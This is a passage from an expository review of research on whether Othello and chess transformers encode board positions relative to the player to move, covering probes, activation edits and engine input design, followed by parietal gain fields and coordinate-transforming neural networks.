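Probe scores don't show whether the network uses the code. Li and colleagues had already edited the board by adjusting activations in small steps until their nonlinear probe reported a different disc. The network then predicted moves that were legal on the edited board, even when no legal game could have produced that board. Nanda and colleagues replaced this procedure with a single addition at each layer:

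x′ = x + αv

x is the layer's activations, v is the probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" on one square, and α sets the strength of the edit. They tested this on 1,000 positions, counting wrong and missing moves as errors.

| Edit | Errors without the edit | Errors with Li and colleagues' method | Errors with the addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc | 2.723 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

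The errors without the edit come from comparing the network's ordinary predictions with the legal moves on the altered board.

These results also help identify the reference frame. A single edit in one position can't show whether a vector stands for "mine" or for one colour, but Nanda and colleagues used the same vector for a square in every test position. If the "mine" vector had stood for one colour, adding it would have produced the wrong disc on one player's turns, and errors would have stayed high in about half the positions. The average of 0.10 is too low for that, provided the 1,000 positions include both players' turns.

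The addition changes the network's moves only if it is made at enough layers. Nanda and colleagues suggest that unedited layers may preserve the original disc, or that later layers may undo the change. When Hazineh and colleagues edited one layer at a time, the edits worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. Edits to the last two layers had no effect, although a linear probe reads the board there with 99.5% accuracy. Their one-layer networks also encoded the board linearly, but editing it didn't steer their moves. In both cases a probe finds a player-relative board that the rest of the computation apparently doesn't use.

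### How alternating attention could produce the code

A transformer keeps a separate set of activations for each move in the list. At each move, an attention head brings in a weighted average of information from that move and the ones before it. Nanda and colleagues found heads in OthelloGPT whose attention weights alternate, so they take in every second move.

Which moves such a head takes in depends on their distance back from the latest move, which is at distance 0.

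| Latest move | Next to move | Moves at distances 1, 3, 5 | Moves at distances 0, 2, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (White's) | Black | 5, 3, 1 (Black's) | 6, 4, 2 (White's) |
| 7 (Black's) | White | 6, 4, 2 (White's) | 7, 5, 3 (Black's) |

A head that draws on odd distances always collects the moves of the player about to move, whichever colour that is. It can mark those squares as "mine", and a head that draws on even distances can mark the others as "yours". Neither head needs information about colour. But the architecture doesn't force this arrangement. The network also receives each move's number in the list, so a head could instead collect the odd-numbered moves, which are Black's, at every position. That would suit a colour-fixed code.

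In Hazineh and colleagues' network, nearly all the heads in layers 3 and 4 were alternating heads, but the share fell to about a fifth in layer 7. The forum post *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* also classes most heads as "mine" or "yours" heads and reports that they typically give less weight to more distant moves.

To track the board, the network must account for flips as well as who placed each disc. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a neuron from earlier work that helps with flips. It responds when someone has just played A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4, and it pushes the network's encoding of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". Because flipped discs always end up with the player who just moved, one such neuron can serve for both colours. In a colour-fixed code, the network would need one neuron to mark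 discs as black after Black's moves and another to mark them as white after White's.

The rule for legal moves has the same symmetry, which is why Hazineh and colleagues consider the player-relative board more natural for the network. On that board, every disc changes its label after every move, which would mean extra work for a network that carried the board forward from one move to the next. A transformer instead works out the board at each position from the list of moves, so it never has to relabel an old board.

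Singh and colleagues also looked for rules of this kind across whole layers. They tried to predict each neuron's activation with a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about which squares were mine, yours or empty, which square a player had just taken and which discs had just flipped. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation for 913 of 2,048 neurons. The trees had no information about colour or whose turn it was, so they should have failed on any neuron that responded to black discs regardless of whose turn it was. The 913 good fits are therefore evidence for player-relative coding in single neurons. The other 1,135 neurons could follow longer rules, or no rule that a tree can express, so their reference frame is unknown.

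### Looking for a second board

A network can encode the board both by colour and relative to the player to move, but the linear probe's score on colour is evidence against this in OthelloGPT. If the same activations also encoded the board linearly by colour, in other directions, a linear probe trained on colour labels would score near 100%, but it scores 75%.

The model could also store a second copy of the player-relative board. To look for one, researchers could remove the directions that a linear probe relies on, then train a new linear probe on what is left. If the new probe scored no better than about 62%, the score for always guessing a square's most common state, there would be no sign of a second linear copy. This test would miss a nonlinear copy.

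Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, asked whether the board code has a simpler structure underneath. An ordinary linear probe needs 192 separate directions, one for each of the three labels on each of the 64 squares. Their probe learns one vector r for each square and one vector f for each label, and converts the activations into a matrix B. Its score for label c on square s is

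score(s, c) = rₛᵀ B f_c

This probe reached 99% accuracy with 52 numbers in each square vector and two in each label vector. It has 56,582 parameters, compared with 98,304 for the ordinary linear probe. The label vectors vary along two axes, one separating empty squares from occupied ones and the other separating the current player's discs from the opponent's.

Lee and colleagues also found that with 64 numbers per square, their probe's directions almost exactly matched those of ordinary linear probes. This is weak evidence of shared structure, because at that size, with two numbers per label, the factorised probe can reproduce the classifications of any set of linear probes. The version with 52 numbers is more informative, though the reduction per square is modest. They also used it to edit several squares at once with almost no errors, but they searched over ten strengths for each edit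 in every test position, which probably makes the result look better than it is.

Lee and colleagues trained their probes only on player-relative labels, so none of this work on shared structure independently tests which frame the network uses. The same problem arises with sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as combinations of a few features, even though they need no labels in training. In *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer*, Du, Hong and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on an Othello network, then ranked the features by how well they separated empty squares, the player's own discs and the opponent's. To test the frame, they would also have had to rank the features by how well they separated black discs from white, then compare the two rankings.

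### How far the network relies on one board

If OthelloGPT worked out the board and then read the legal moves from it, the correct board should appear in earlier layers than the correct moves. Nanda and colleagues found that this order often reverses from about move 30. Late in the game most empty squares are legal moves, so a shortcut such as "empty and surrounded by my discs" may be enough. The board still matters in these positions, since editing the model's internal board after move 30 reduced errors from 1.988 to 0.112.

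Singh and colleagues got a similarly mixed result when they switched off neurons whose trees responded to one line that makes a square legal. They compared positions where that line was present with positions where a different line made the same square legal. For squares outside the middle sixteen, the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of positions with the chosen line and 0.76% of the comparison positions. The neurons do what their trees describe, but in most positions the network still gave the move a substantial probability without them.

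Vafa and colleagues (2024) posed a stronger challenge in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* by testing whether a network treats different openings as equivalent when they lead to the same board. A network trained on championship games usually didn't. It also broke down immediately when the researchers replaced some of its moves with other legal ones, while a network trained on random games kept producing nearly perfect games. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, take the championship result as a sign that a network can have near-perfect probe scores and still rely on memorised sequences.

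That is a fair warning about probes in general, but it applies less to the player-relative finding, because Nanda and colleagues and Hazineh and colleagues both studied networks trained on random games. Even networks trained this way get worse as the game goes on. Cao and colleagues found that the probability such a network gives to illegal moves rises through the game and reaches 7.1% at move 58. Garg's figure of 99.94% is compatible with this because it concerns only the move the network predicts, not the probability it gives to other moves.

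### What happens after a pass

The move list doesn't mark a pass and continues with the opponent's next move, so after a pass, the odd and even move numbers no longer belong to the same players as before. In this example, White has to pass after move 41.

| Latest move | Made by | Next to move | Next to move according to odd and even numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | White | Black | Black |
| 41 | Black | Black | White |
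| 42 | Black | White | Black |
| 43 | White | Black | White |

After a pass in Othello, the player about to move differs from the one strict alternation would predict, until someone passes again. So "player-relative" could describe two different codes in OthelloGPT. "Mine" could refer to the player who is actually about to move, or to the player who would be about to move if nobody had ever passed.

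The network's predictions mostly take passes into account. Garg found that 98.67% of its predictions after a pass are legal, so errors are about 20 times as frequent as they are overall, but still rare. A network that inferred whose turn it is only from whether the move number is odd or even would do far worse. After move 41 it would try to predict a legal move for White, who has none. After move 42 it would predict moves for Black when it is White's turn. Cao and colleagues treat moves for the wrong player as a separate kind of rule violation, and their linear probes can distinguish them from legal moves.

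Legal predictions after a pass don't show which board the network encodes. It might relabel every disc, or it might keep labelling discs by odd and even move numbers and correct for the pass in later layers. The alternating heads give some reason to suspect the second, because *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* reports that attention patterns hardly vary from game to game. After move 43 in the example, a head that always attends to moves at odd distances would combine Black's move 42 with White's moves 40, 38 and 36. But passes may be too rare for a shift in the pattern to show up in an average over games.

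Probe scores could show whether the network's code follows the real side to move or whether the move number is odd or even, but the published averages don't. Nanda and colleagues and Lee and colleagues both use odd and even move numbers to label discs as "mine". If the code follows the real side to move, their probes should get nearly every disc wrong after a pass. Nanda and colleagues did see accuracy drop late in the game, when passes are likelier, but a network that tracks crowded boards less well would produce the same drop. Garg's error counts imply that less than 5% of positions come after a pass. If the true share is close to 5%, a probe with odd-and-even labels could hardly have reached 99.6% accuracy on a code that follows the real side to move. If the share is a small fraction of 1%, the average can't distinguish the two codes.

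A direct test would train a probe on games without passes, then score it on occupied squares after a single pass, with labels still set by whether the move number is odd or even. A score near 100% would mean that the model's encoding follows move numbers, while a score near 0% would mean that it follows whose turn it actually is. No one appears to have published this test.

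## Chess models and engines

Several researchers have trained transformers on lists of chess moves, so we can test whether the Othello result carries over to chess. But chess is less symmetrical than Othello. Its rows, called ranks, are numbered 1 to 8 from White's side, and White's pawns move up the ranks while Black's move down. A pawn on e4 can move to e5 if it is White's and to e3 if it is Black's, so "my pawn is on e4" doesn't determine where the pawn can go.

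For the same description to permit the same moves for both players, the encoding must also flip the board on Black's turns, so that rank r becomes 9 − r. The pawns of the player to move then always advance up the board. The columns keep their letters, so both kings still start in column e. This gives three encodings, and the table shows how each would describe a white knight on f3.

| Encoding | White to move | Black to move |
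|---|---|---|
| Colour-fixed | White knight on f3 | White knight on f3 |
| Player-relative, fixed squares | My knight on f3 | Your knight on f3 |
| Player-relative, flipped board | My knight on f3 | Your knight on f6 |

Flipping the board to the perspective of the side to move makes chess more like navigation than Othello is, because the side to move then determines which way is forward, as heading does in space. A network trained on move lists may not benefit from flipping. It could reuse everything it learned about one colour for the other, but game records use fixed names for the squares, so it would have to convert Black's moves back to those names. With fixed squares it would avoid that step, and it could still share the rules for knights, bishops, rooks and queens, which move the same way in both directions.

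### Karvonen's chess models

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained two transformers on 16 million human games from the website Lichess. One had 8 layers and 25 million parameters, and the other had 16 layers and 50 million. They learned to predict game records such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3" one character at a time, without access to the board or the rules. The smaller model made legal moves 99.6% of the time and the larger one 99.8%. Memorisation can't explain these rates, because in a sample of 100 games, every game had reached a sequence of moves that wasn't in the training data by the tenth turn.

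Karvonen then trained a linear probe for each square, with 13 possible labels: empty, or one of six piece types from either side. At the best layer, the probes classified 99.1% of squares correctly in the smaller model and 99.6% in the larger, or about one wrong square in every four boards for the larger model. Probes on networks with random weights scored about 75%.

To check whether the models used this board, Karvonen picked a piece that the model was about to move and subtracted the probe's direction for that piece on that square from the activations, leaving the game record unchanged. If the edit worked, the model's next moves should be legal on a board without the piece. The table shows the percentage of moves that were legal, with five moves sampled in each of 5,000 positions.

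| Model | Edited board, no edit to activations | Edited board, after the edit | Original board, after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 layers | 41.0 | 90.4 | 81.8 |
| 16 layers | 40.5 | 92.0 | 85.4 |

The score without the edit is low mainly because the models often tried to move the missing piece. A model could raise its score just by not moving that piece, since most other moves stay legal. But the last column shows an effect beyond avoiding the piece. At least 6.6% of the larger model's moves were legal on the edited board and illegal on the original, which is possible only if removing the piece made a new move legal, for instance by letting another piece land on its square.

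### One set of probes for each side

These results show that the models track the board and use that information, but not which reference frame they use. In *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation*, a blog post that preceded the paper, Karvonen (2024) stated that the model represents pieces as "my" and "their" pieces instead of white and black ones, and guessed that it learns one "program" for choosing a move and reuses it for both players.

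The paper's probes can't test this claim. Karvonen trained one set of 64 probes on positions with White to move and a separate set on positions with Black to move, so "mine" always means white in the first set and black in the second. Relabelling every "my pawn" in the first set as "white pawn" would not change the probes or their scores. One would therefore expect 99.6% accuracy from any of the three encodings. The edits can't test the claim either, provided each side's vectors were used only on that side's turns.

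Nanda and colleagues avoided this problem in the Othello experiment by using the same probe for both players' turns and swapping the labels after every move.

A later study, *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024), has the same limitation. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues trained more than 500 sparse autoencoders on each of two networks, OthelloGPT and the smaller chess model. They report that the features they could interpret were usually relative to the player to move, as in "my king is pinned". To avoid complications from this, they took activations only from the character just before White's moves, where "mine" and "white" again mean the same thing. They also write that linear probes had failed on chess models with black and white labels, but they cite Karvonen's paper for this, and it reports no such test.

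One feature that Karvonen and colleagues found is better evidence for a player-relative code. It responded to a black knight on e7 when White was to move and to a white knight on e2 when Black was to move. They suggest that it may represent an opponent's knight in column e, one square from the opponent's back rank. Such a feature would require the model to label pieces as "mine" or "yours" and to flip the board according to whose turn it is. But they give only one example for each side, and they say that how they matched features to board properties was subjective. To test the interpretation, someone would have to count how often the feature also responds to the player's own knights, or to an opponent's knight on the unflipped square, such as a white knight on e7 when Black is to move.

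### Colour labels on both sides' turns

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, provide the main opposing evidence. They trained 24 transformers, each with 12 layers and 86 million parameters, on six collections of games. Their notation writes each move as its starting and destination squares, such as "g1f3", with one token (unit of text) per square. They read the board at the last token of each move, whichever side had made it, using colour-fixed labels.

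They trained half of their models to predict the next token in the record and the other half to assign equal probability to every legal option. They also trained a version of each kind jointly with its board probe, so that training rewarded the network for making the board easy to read. The table gives the percentage of squares classified correctly and omits the jointly trained versions. "Occupied" covers squares that held a piece and empty squares where the probe reported one.

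| Training games | Next token: all squares | Next token: occupied | All legal options: all squares | All legal options: occupied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 random | 84.2 | 60.1 | 82.4 | 56.3 |
| 2 million random | 91.8 | 78.6 | 87.5 | 68.4 |
| 10 million random | 95.5 | 88.1 | 94.1 | 84.5 |
| 500,000 high-quality | 90.1 | 74.7 | 88.5 | 70.4 |
| 8 million by the engine Stockfish | 96.4 | 88.6 | 95.8 | 86.7 |
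| 16 million from Lichess | 97.0 | 91.8 | 97.3 | 92.6 |

The overall scores make the probes look more accurate than they are, because most squares are empty and easy to classify. An accuracy of 97% means about two wrong squares per board, all among the roughly two dozen occupied ones. Still, the probes got 92.6% of occupied squares right, far more than the linear colour probes in Othello, which got only about half of the discs right. Taken at face value, this suggests that these chess models encode colour at least partly linearly.

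However, colour is much easier to guess in chess. The argument that a linear probe can't recover colour from a player-relative code depends on each disc being equally likely to be black or white. In chess, a piece on g1 is usually White's, and a pawn on the second rank is nearly always White's, because pawns never retreat. If the directions for "my knight" and "your knight" have something in common, a linear probe on a purely player-relative code could still read the type of piece on a square and assign it to the side that usually occupies that square. If that guess were right 85% of the time, the probe would score 85% on occupied squares without reading any piece's colour.

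So the scores should be compared with a baseline like the one Garg proposes, the accuracy possible from knowing each piece's type and square but not its owner. Balogh and Jelasity don't report one. The models trained on random games offer a partial check, since random play scatters the pieces more than human play does. With 10 million random games, the colour probe still got 88.1% of occupied squares right, which is harder to explain by the pieces' usual positions. But even random games start from the standard position and pawns can't retreat, so a piece's square still gives some evidence of its colour.

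Balogh and Jelasity describe their accuracies as comparable to Karvonen's and sometimes better, but this is true only of their jointly trained probes, which scored from 97.9% to almost exactly 100%. Without joint training, their best probe misclassified 2.7% of squares, three to seven times Karvonen's error rates. The colour labels might explain the gap, but the studies also differ in other ways. Balogh and Jelasity probed only the last layer, while Karvonen reported results from the best layer, the sixth of 8 in one model and the twelfth of 16 in the other. Karvonen's notation also names the type of piece that moves, whereas "g1f3" gives only the squares, so the model has to infer the piece.

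Balogh and Jelasity do not report player-relative probes on the same models, which would be the most direct comparison. If "mine" and "yours" labels raised the score on occupied squares from 92% to 99%, the colour probe would probably have been relying on guesses. If the score fell, that would be strong evidence that the models encode pieces by colour rather than relative to the player.

The jointly trained models can't fill this gap, since their training pushed them towards a colour-fixed board, but they do show that a transformer can represent such a board linearly. In *CHESS-WORLD-MODEL*, Walker and Lyons (2026) trained networks of several designs, including a transformer, solely to output the colour-fixed position after every move. The largest networks got the whole position right at least 99.95% of the time in human games, and 96.6% to 99.0% of the time in random games of the same lengths.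 So if an ordinary chess model lacks a colour-fixed board, it is probably not because transformers can't learn one.

### Whether the chess models use the board

Balogh and Jelasity also tested whether their models relied on the boards their probes found, and concluded that most didn't. In one test, an adversary playing White chose whichever legal move made the probe most wrong about the board. If the model depended on that board, it should have made mistakes. The adversary forced a mistake in 54.1% of games against the next-token model trained on 10 million random games, compared with 67.3% for an opponent playing random moves and 97.2% for one that directly sought illegal replies.

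These figures understate the connection because they count both illegal moves and wrong predictions that the game had ended. If only illegal moves count, the adversary that misled the probe succeeded in 13.4% of games and the random player in 9.3%. The adversary likewise overtakes the random player or has a similar lead in 11 of the 12 models trained on random games. This makes the comparison with random play poor evidence that the models ignore the board. It doesn't prove that they use it, since an unusual position could confuse the probe and the model separately.

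Another test compared the direction of change in the activations that would improve the probe's answer with the direction that would improve the model's prediction. The two directions were nearly at right angles in all 24 models, which suggests that the probe and the prediction depend on different parts of the activations.

This result applies only to the last layer. After that layer, the network only has to convert its activations into a choice of token, so any computation that depends on the board should have happened earlier. Karvonen's edits to single layers of the smaller chess model fit this explanation. Editing the fifth layer made 85.5% of moves legal on the edited board, but editing the eighth and last layer made only 42.5% legal, compared with 41.0% without any edit. Hazineh and colleagues saw the same pattern in Othello. Balogh and Jelasity's models may therefore use a board in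 their middle layers, in either frame.

### How to settle the question

The decisive experiment would train linear probes for each of the three encodings on the same activations, pooled from White's and Black's turns. Testing "mine" and "yours" only on fixed squares wouldn't be enough. If the network flips the board, a probe for f3 would have to read one part of the activations on White's turns and another on Black's, which a linear probe can't do because it uses the same weights on every turn. The experiment should probe every layer and report accuracy on occupied squares separately, alongside the baseline.

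A transfer test would distinguish the codes even more clearly. The researcher would train probes with colour labels on White's turns only, then test them on Black's turns. The table shows what the probes should output for a white knight on f3.

| Network's code | Probes' report on Black's turn |
|---|---|
| Colour-fixed | White knight on f3 |
| Player-relative, fixed squares | Black knight on f3 |
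| Player-relative, flipped board | Black knight on f6 |

Each code produces a different mistake or none, so the answer wouldn't depend on a small difference in accuracy. Karvonen has already trained most of what this test requires. The probes trained on White's turns only need to be scored on Black's, and the probes trained on Black's turns can check whether the board is readable there at all. In the game record, a full stop comes before White's moves and a space before Black's, which could change the activations for reasons unrelated to the board. Balogh and Jelasity's models largely avoid this problem, because nearly every move by either side ends with the name of a square.

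If the probes transferred, the researcher could take an edit learned on White's turns, apply it to a middle layer on Black's turns, and see which piece the model stops treating as present.

### Engines with a player-relative board

In many chess engines, the designers chose the reference frame themselves. AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess, shogi and Go program, receives the board as a stack of 8-by-8 grids called planes. Each plane marks the squares that hold one type of piece, with separate planes for the current player's pieces and the opponent's. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) describes the 112-plane input of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine built on the same principles. Thirteen planes describe each of the last eight positions, and eight more hold facts such as castling rights and the current player's colour. All eight positions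 use the current player's point of view, including those in which it was the opponent's turn.

Leela's designers also flip the board. Monroe and Chalmers, who have trained networks for Leela, do the same for their own transformer in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024). The flip lets a network learn a pattern, such as a trapped rook, once and recognise it for either colour. Without it, the network would have to learn upward and downward pawn moves separately.

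Flipping the board for Black also shortens the list of possible moves, because pawns promote only on rank 8. Leela's list has 1,858 entries, of which 1,792 are queen and knight moves between squares. The other 66 come from the 22 ways a pawn can step or capture onto the last rank, each with three further choices of new piece. A fixed board would need another 66 entries for Black's promotions on rank 1. This saving is small, and the main benefit of the flip is that the network can apply what it learns from one side's positions to the other's.

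Player-relative inputs may not be enough when the rules treat the players differently. In Go, White usually receives extra points to make up for moving second, so the same arrangement of the player's own and opponent's stones can be winning for one colour and losing for the other. AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, therefore had an input plane for the colour of the player to move.

Most modern chess engines evaluate positions with an efficiently updatable neural network (NNUE). Its first layer stores a list of learned numbers for each piece on each square and adds up the lists for the pieces on the board. After an ordinary move, the engine only subtracts the list for the piece's old square and adds the one for its new square. If the input switched to the other player's point of view after every move, every input entry would change and this shortcut would be useless.

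NNUE engines avoid the problem by keeping two running totals, one from White's point of view and one from Black's. Each total keeps a fixed point of view, so updating both after a move takes little computation. The engine then passes them to the next layer, placing the total for the player to move before the opponent's. Only this order depends on whose turn it is, and it makes the input to the later layers player-relative.

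These networks can't provide evidence that a player-relative frame emerges from training, because their input already uses that frame. Monroe and Chalmers found an attention head in their largest network that always attends to the opponent's queen, and another that attends to all of the opponent's pieces about equally. Such heads would be evidence of a learned player-relative code in a model trained on game records, but here the input already marks which pieces belong to the opponent, so a head can attend to them without information about their colour.

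A chess engine could provide evidence about learned frames if its input labelled pieces as white or black, always showed the board from the same side, and separately indicated whose turn it is. Probes at successive layers could then show whether the network converts the colours to "mine" and "yours", and whether it also flips the ranks.

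## Networks trained to convert coordinates, and gain fields in parietal cortex

To reach for a cup while reading a newspaper, a person has to combine where the cup's image falls on the retina with where the eyes are pointing. If the eyes point 20° to the left and the image lies 30° to the right of the centre of gaze, the cup is 10° to the right of the nose. For moderate angles, to a good approximation,

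head-centred position = retinal position + eye position

Both positions are egocentric, because the eye and the head belong to the agent. But replacing eye position with head direction in the same sum gives a compass direction, so a mechanism that solves the first problem could also solve the second.

### Gain fields in area 7a

Area 7a is part of the posterior parietal cortex. Monkeys and people with damage to this region can see but have trouble reaching accurately for what they see. *The role of the posterior parietal cortex in coordinate transformations* (Andersen and Zipser, 1988) describes recordings from area 7a in monkeys whose heads were held still. The researchers first mapped each neuron's receptive field, the region in which a flash of light makes it fire. They then had the monkey look in nine directions, 20° apart, and flashed the light at the same spot on the retina each time.

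If the neurons were purely eye-centred, the response should have been the same in all nine directions. It usually wasn't. One neuron fired vigorously when the monkey looked up and to the left, and not at all when it looked down and to the right. But the receptive fields hadn't moved to stay at one place in front of the head either. They kept their position on the retina, and only the strength of the response changed. This is a gain field, which Andersen and Zipser modelled as a product:

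response = f(retinal position) × g(eye position)

In an example with invented numbers, a neuron responds most strongly to stimuli 10° to the right of the centre of gaze, where f is 40 spikes per second, and f falls to 20 for stimuli 20° to either side of that point. The gain g rises from 0.25 when the eyes point 20° left to 0.75 when they point 20° right.

| Eye position | Stimulus on the retina | Stimulus relative to the head | f | g | Spikes per second |
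|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20° left | 10° right | 10° left | 40 | 0.25 | 10 |
| Ahead | 10° right | 10° right | 40 | 0.5 | 20 |
| 20° right | 10° right | 30° right | 40 | 0.75 | 30 |
| 20° left | 30° right | 10° right | 20 | 0.25 | 5 |
| 20° right | 10° left | 10° right | 20 | 0.75 | 15 |

The first three rows have the same retinal position but different responses. The second, fourth and fifth rows have the same head-centred position, and their responses also differ. The neuron's preferred position moves with the eyes, so its shift index is 1. This neuron alone is not enough to determine the head-centred position. Ten spikes per second could mean a stimulus 10° to the left of the head (the first row), or one 30° to the right with the eyes straight ahead. Determining the position takes several neurons with different receptive fields and gains.

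Andersen and Zipser measured complete gain fields for 87 neurons. In 16 of them, eye position had no effect on the response to the flash. In 55% of the rest, the response rose more or less steadily as gaze shifted in one direction, so a plot of response against horizontal and vertical eye position looked like a tilted plane. When they counted all of a neuron's firing, including its background activity, the figure was 78%.

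When the monkey looks in a new direction, the image of the rest of the room on its retina also changes, which could have produced the effect. The researchers therefore made many of the recordings in darkness. They also used prisms to make the monkey turn its eyes without changing where the background fell on the retina, and 11 of 12 neurons behaved as before.

### Zipser and Andersen's network

None of the recorded neurons was tuned to the same head-centred position at every eye position. Zipser and Andersen wanted to know whether neurons with gain fields could still encode head-centred position as a group, so they trained a small network to add a stimulus's position on the retina to the position of the eyes.

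The input had 104 units. A 10-by-10 grid covered the visual field at 8° intervals, with each unit responding most strongly to a stimulus at its own retinal position and less to stimuli further away. The other four units represented eye position, with one pair for horizontal and one for vertical, and the activity of the two units in each pair rose in opposite directions. All the inputs fed a hidden layer, which had nine units in one of the simulations Andersen and Zipser show. The hidden layer fed two or four output units, which were trained so that their activity rose steadily with the stimulus's head-centred position. In another version, each output unit instead had a bell-shaped receptive field around one head-centred position.

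Each hidden and output unit summed its weighted inputs and passed the total through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that stays near 0 for low totals and levels off at 1 for high ones. The weights started random. After each example, the backpropagation algorithm compared the output with the correct answer, worked backwards to find how each weight had contributed to the error, and adjusted the weights to reduce the error. After about 1,000 trials, the average error was smaller than the 8° spacing of the retinal units, and it continued to shrink.

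The researchers then tested the hidden units the way they had tested the neurons. The units' receptive fields stayed fixed relative to the retina, and their responses varied with eye position, mostly as a tilted plane. Many of the receptive fields were large and oddly shaped, as they are in area 7a. The network did not reproduce the 22% of neurons whose response peaked at one eye position, and Andersen and Zipser suggest that these neurons may not take part in the conversion.

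### How much of the match comes from the architecture

The resemblance is striking, but some of it doesn't depend on training. A hidden unit's activity is

s(F(retinal position) + H(eye position) + b)

where s is the sigmoid, F and H are the weighted inputs from the retinal and eye units, and b is a constant. The sigmoid always rises with its input, so whichever retinal position gives the largest F also gives the strongest response, wherever the eyes are pointing. The peak of the receptive field therefore can't move on the retina, whatever the weights. If the eye units are linear, H is a tilted plane from the outset, and the sigmoid only bends it.

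The formula also explains how a unit that adds its inputs can seem to multiply them. The low end of the sigmoid is close to an exponential, and e^(F + H) equals e^F × e^H. Andersen and Zipser point out that a unit working in the middle of its range adds the two signals instead, so eye position changes its background activity but not its response to the flash. Near the top of the range, a strong eye signal brings the unit close to its maximum output and the flash can add little, so the background and the response change in opposite directions. Andersen and Zipser had seen all of these patterns in real neurons.

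So a network with random weights should have gain fields too. Training does affect the shape of the receptive fields. The most complicated ones in area 7a, which have several equal peaks, look like those of the untrained network and were rare in trained units. Training also has to balance F against H so that the outputs add the two positions correctly.

A change of learning rule gave much the same result. Backpropagation requires each connection to receive a detailed error signal, which is hard to reconcile with what biologists know about real neurons. Mazzoni, Andersen and Jordan, in *AR-P learning applied to a network model of cortical area 7a*, instead sent every unit the same reward r, which was 1 for a correct answer and fell to 0 when the answer was more than 80° off. The hidden and output units switched on at random, with a probability that depended on their inputs. If unit i had probability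 p of switching on, and x was 1 if it did and 0 if it didn't, the weight from input unit j changed by

Δw = ρ[r(x − p) + λ(1 − r)(1 − x − p)]xⱼ

where xⱼ is the input unit's activity, ρ is the learning rate (typically 0.3) and λ is a small constant (typically 0.01). A high reward makes the unit more likely to repeat what it just did, and a low one makes it slightly more likely to do the opposite.

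Learning was more erratic than with backpropagation but took about as long, and the hidden units again had roughly planar gain fields and large receptive fields. Mazzoni and colleagues concluded that these properties probably come from the layered architecture and from training on correct answers. The formula above supports the claim about architecture, since their hidden units also pass a sum of retinal and eye-position inputs through a sigmoid. Networks with several hidden layers provide better evidence that learning favours gain fields. Units beyond the first layer of these networks could have receptive fields that move on the retina, but *Coordinate transformations in the representation of spatial information* (Andersen, Snyder and colleagues, 1993) reports gain fields in every hidden layer.

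The network shows that a population can supply head-centred positions even though none of its units has a head-centred receptive field. A researcher who classified the hidden units one at a time would call the whole layer eye-centred.

### One population, several frames

Pouget and Sejnowski (1997), in *Spatial Transformations in the Parietal Cortex Using Basis Functions*, went further and argued that such a population need not represent location in any one reference frame. They proposed that parietal neurons compute basis functions of retinal position and eye position. Basis functions are simple functions whose weighted sums can approximate many other functions, as sums of sines and cosines can.

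In a simplified case, there are three possible retinal positions and three eye positions, and each of nine units responds to only one combination. The table gives the head-centred position for each unit's combination.

| | Eyes 20° left | Eyes ahead | Eyes 20° right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Image 20° left of gaze** | 40° left | 20° left | Ahead |
| **Image at centre of gaze** | 20° left | Ahead | 20° right |
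| **Image 20° right of gaze** | Ahead | 20° right | 40° right |

Adding up the three units marked "ahead", which lie on a diagonal, gives a detector for stimuli straight ahead of the head. Adding up the middle row gives a detector for stimuli at the centre of gaze, and adding up the middle column gives one for eyes that point straight ahead. A linear probe could decode all three variables perfectly from the same nine units.

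A detector for "ahead of the head" has to respond to particular pairings of retinal position and eye position. If three units carried only retinal position and another three only eye position, it would fail for the same reason as the linear colour probe in Othello. The head-centred position as a number would still be easy to read from separate units, because it is the sum of the two positions. The steadily rising outputs of Zipser and Andersen's network only had to represent this sum, so that version of the task didn't require gain fields. The version with bell-shaped outputs did require units that combine the two signals nonlinearly.

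Real gain fields usually rise steadily with eye position and don't pick out one value, but subtracting two that start to rise at different points leaves a response to a limited range. Pouget and Sejnowski used units of the form

h(r, e) = exp(−(r − rᵢ)² / 2σ²) / (1 + exp(−(e − eᵢ) / T))

where r is retinal position and e is eye position. The numerator is a bell-shaped receptive field centred on rᵢ, with σ = 18°, and the denominator makes the gain rise as a sigmoid around eᵢ, with T = 8°. They used 11 values of rᵢ and 11 of eᵢ, which gave 121 units, and fitted two weighted sums to them. One was to reproduce a head-centred receptive field and the other an eye-centred one. On average, both came within 3% of their targets.

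A population like this supports several reference frames, and each readout gets one of them, so which frame is used depends on the readout.

Pouget and Sejnowski also identified two conditions that would count against their account if violated. Neurons must combine the two signals nonlinearly, and their response to each signal must itself be nonlinear. From recordings in area 7a and a neighbouring area, they judged that at least 71% of the neurons met the first condition. The tilted planes seemed to violate the second, but a sigmoid sampled at only nine eye positions can look like a plane. They extended the fitted planes of 174 neurons and found that, for many, firing would reach zero within 40° of straight ahead, the normal range of eye movements. A response that levels off at zero within that range isn't linear, although the calculation assumes that it is linear up to that point.

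Another test comes from people with damage to one parietal lobe, who often neglect things on the opposite side. If the lobe holds basis functions, the neglect shouldn't be confined to one reference frame. Studies from 1987 fit this account, since they found deficits in both retinal and environmental coordinates, but their results were known before the model's prediction.

The drawback is that this approach needs many units. The 121 units handle only horizontal positions. With 11 values for each variable, adding vertical retinal and eye position raises the total to 11⁴ = 14,641 units, and adding horizontal and vertical head position raises it to 11⁶, or about 1.8 million. Zipser and Andersen's network needed only a handful of hidden units, but those units suited only the output the network had learned. Pouget and Sejnowski suggest a compromise in which the brain has several modules, each supporting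 two or three frames.

### Heads, hands and fields that shift part of the way

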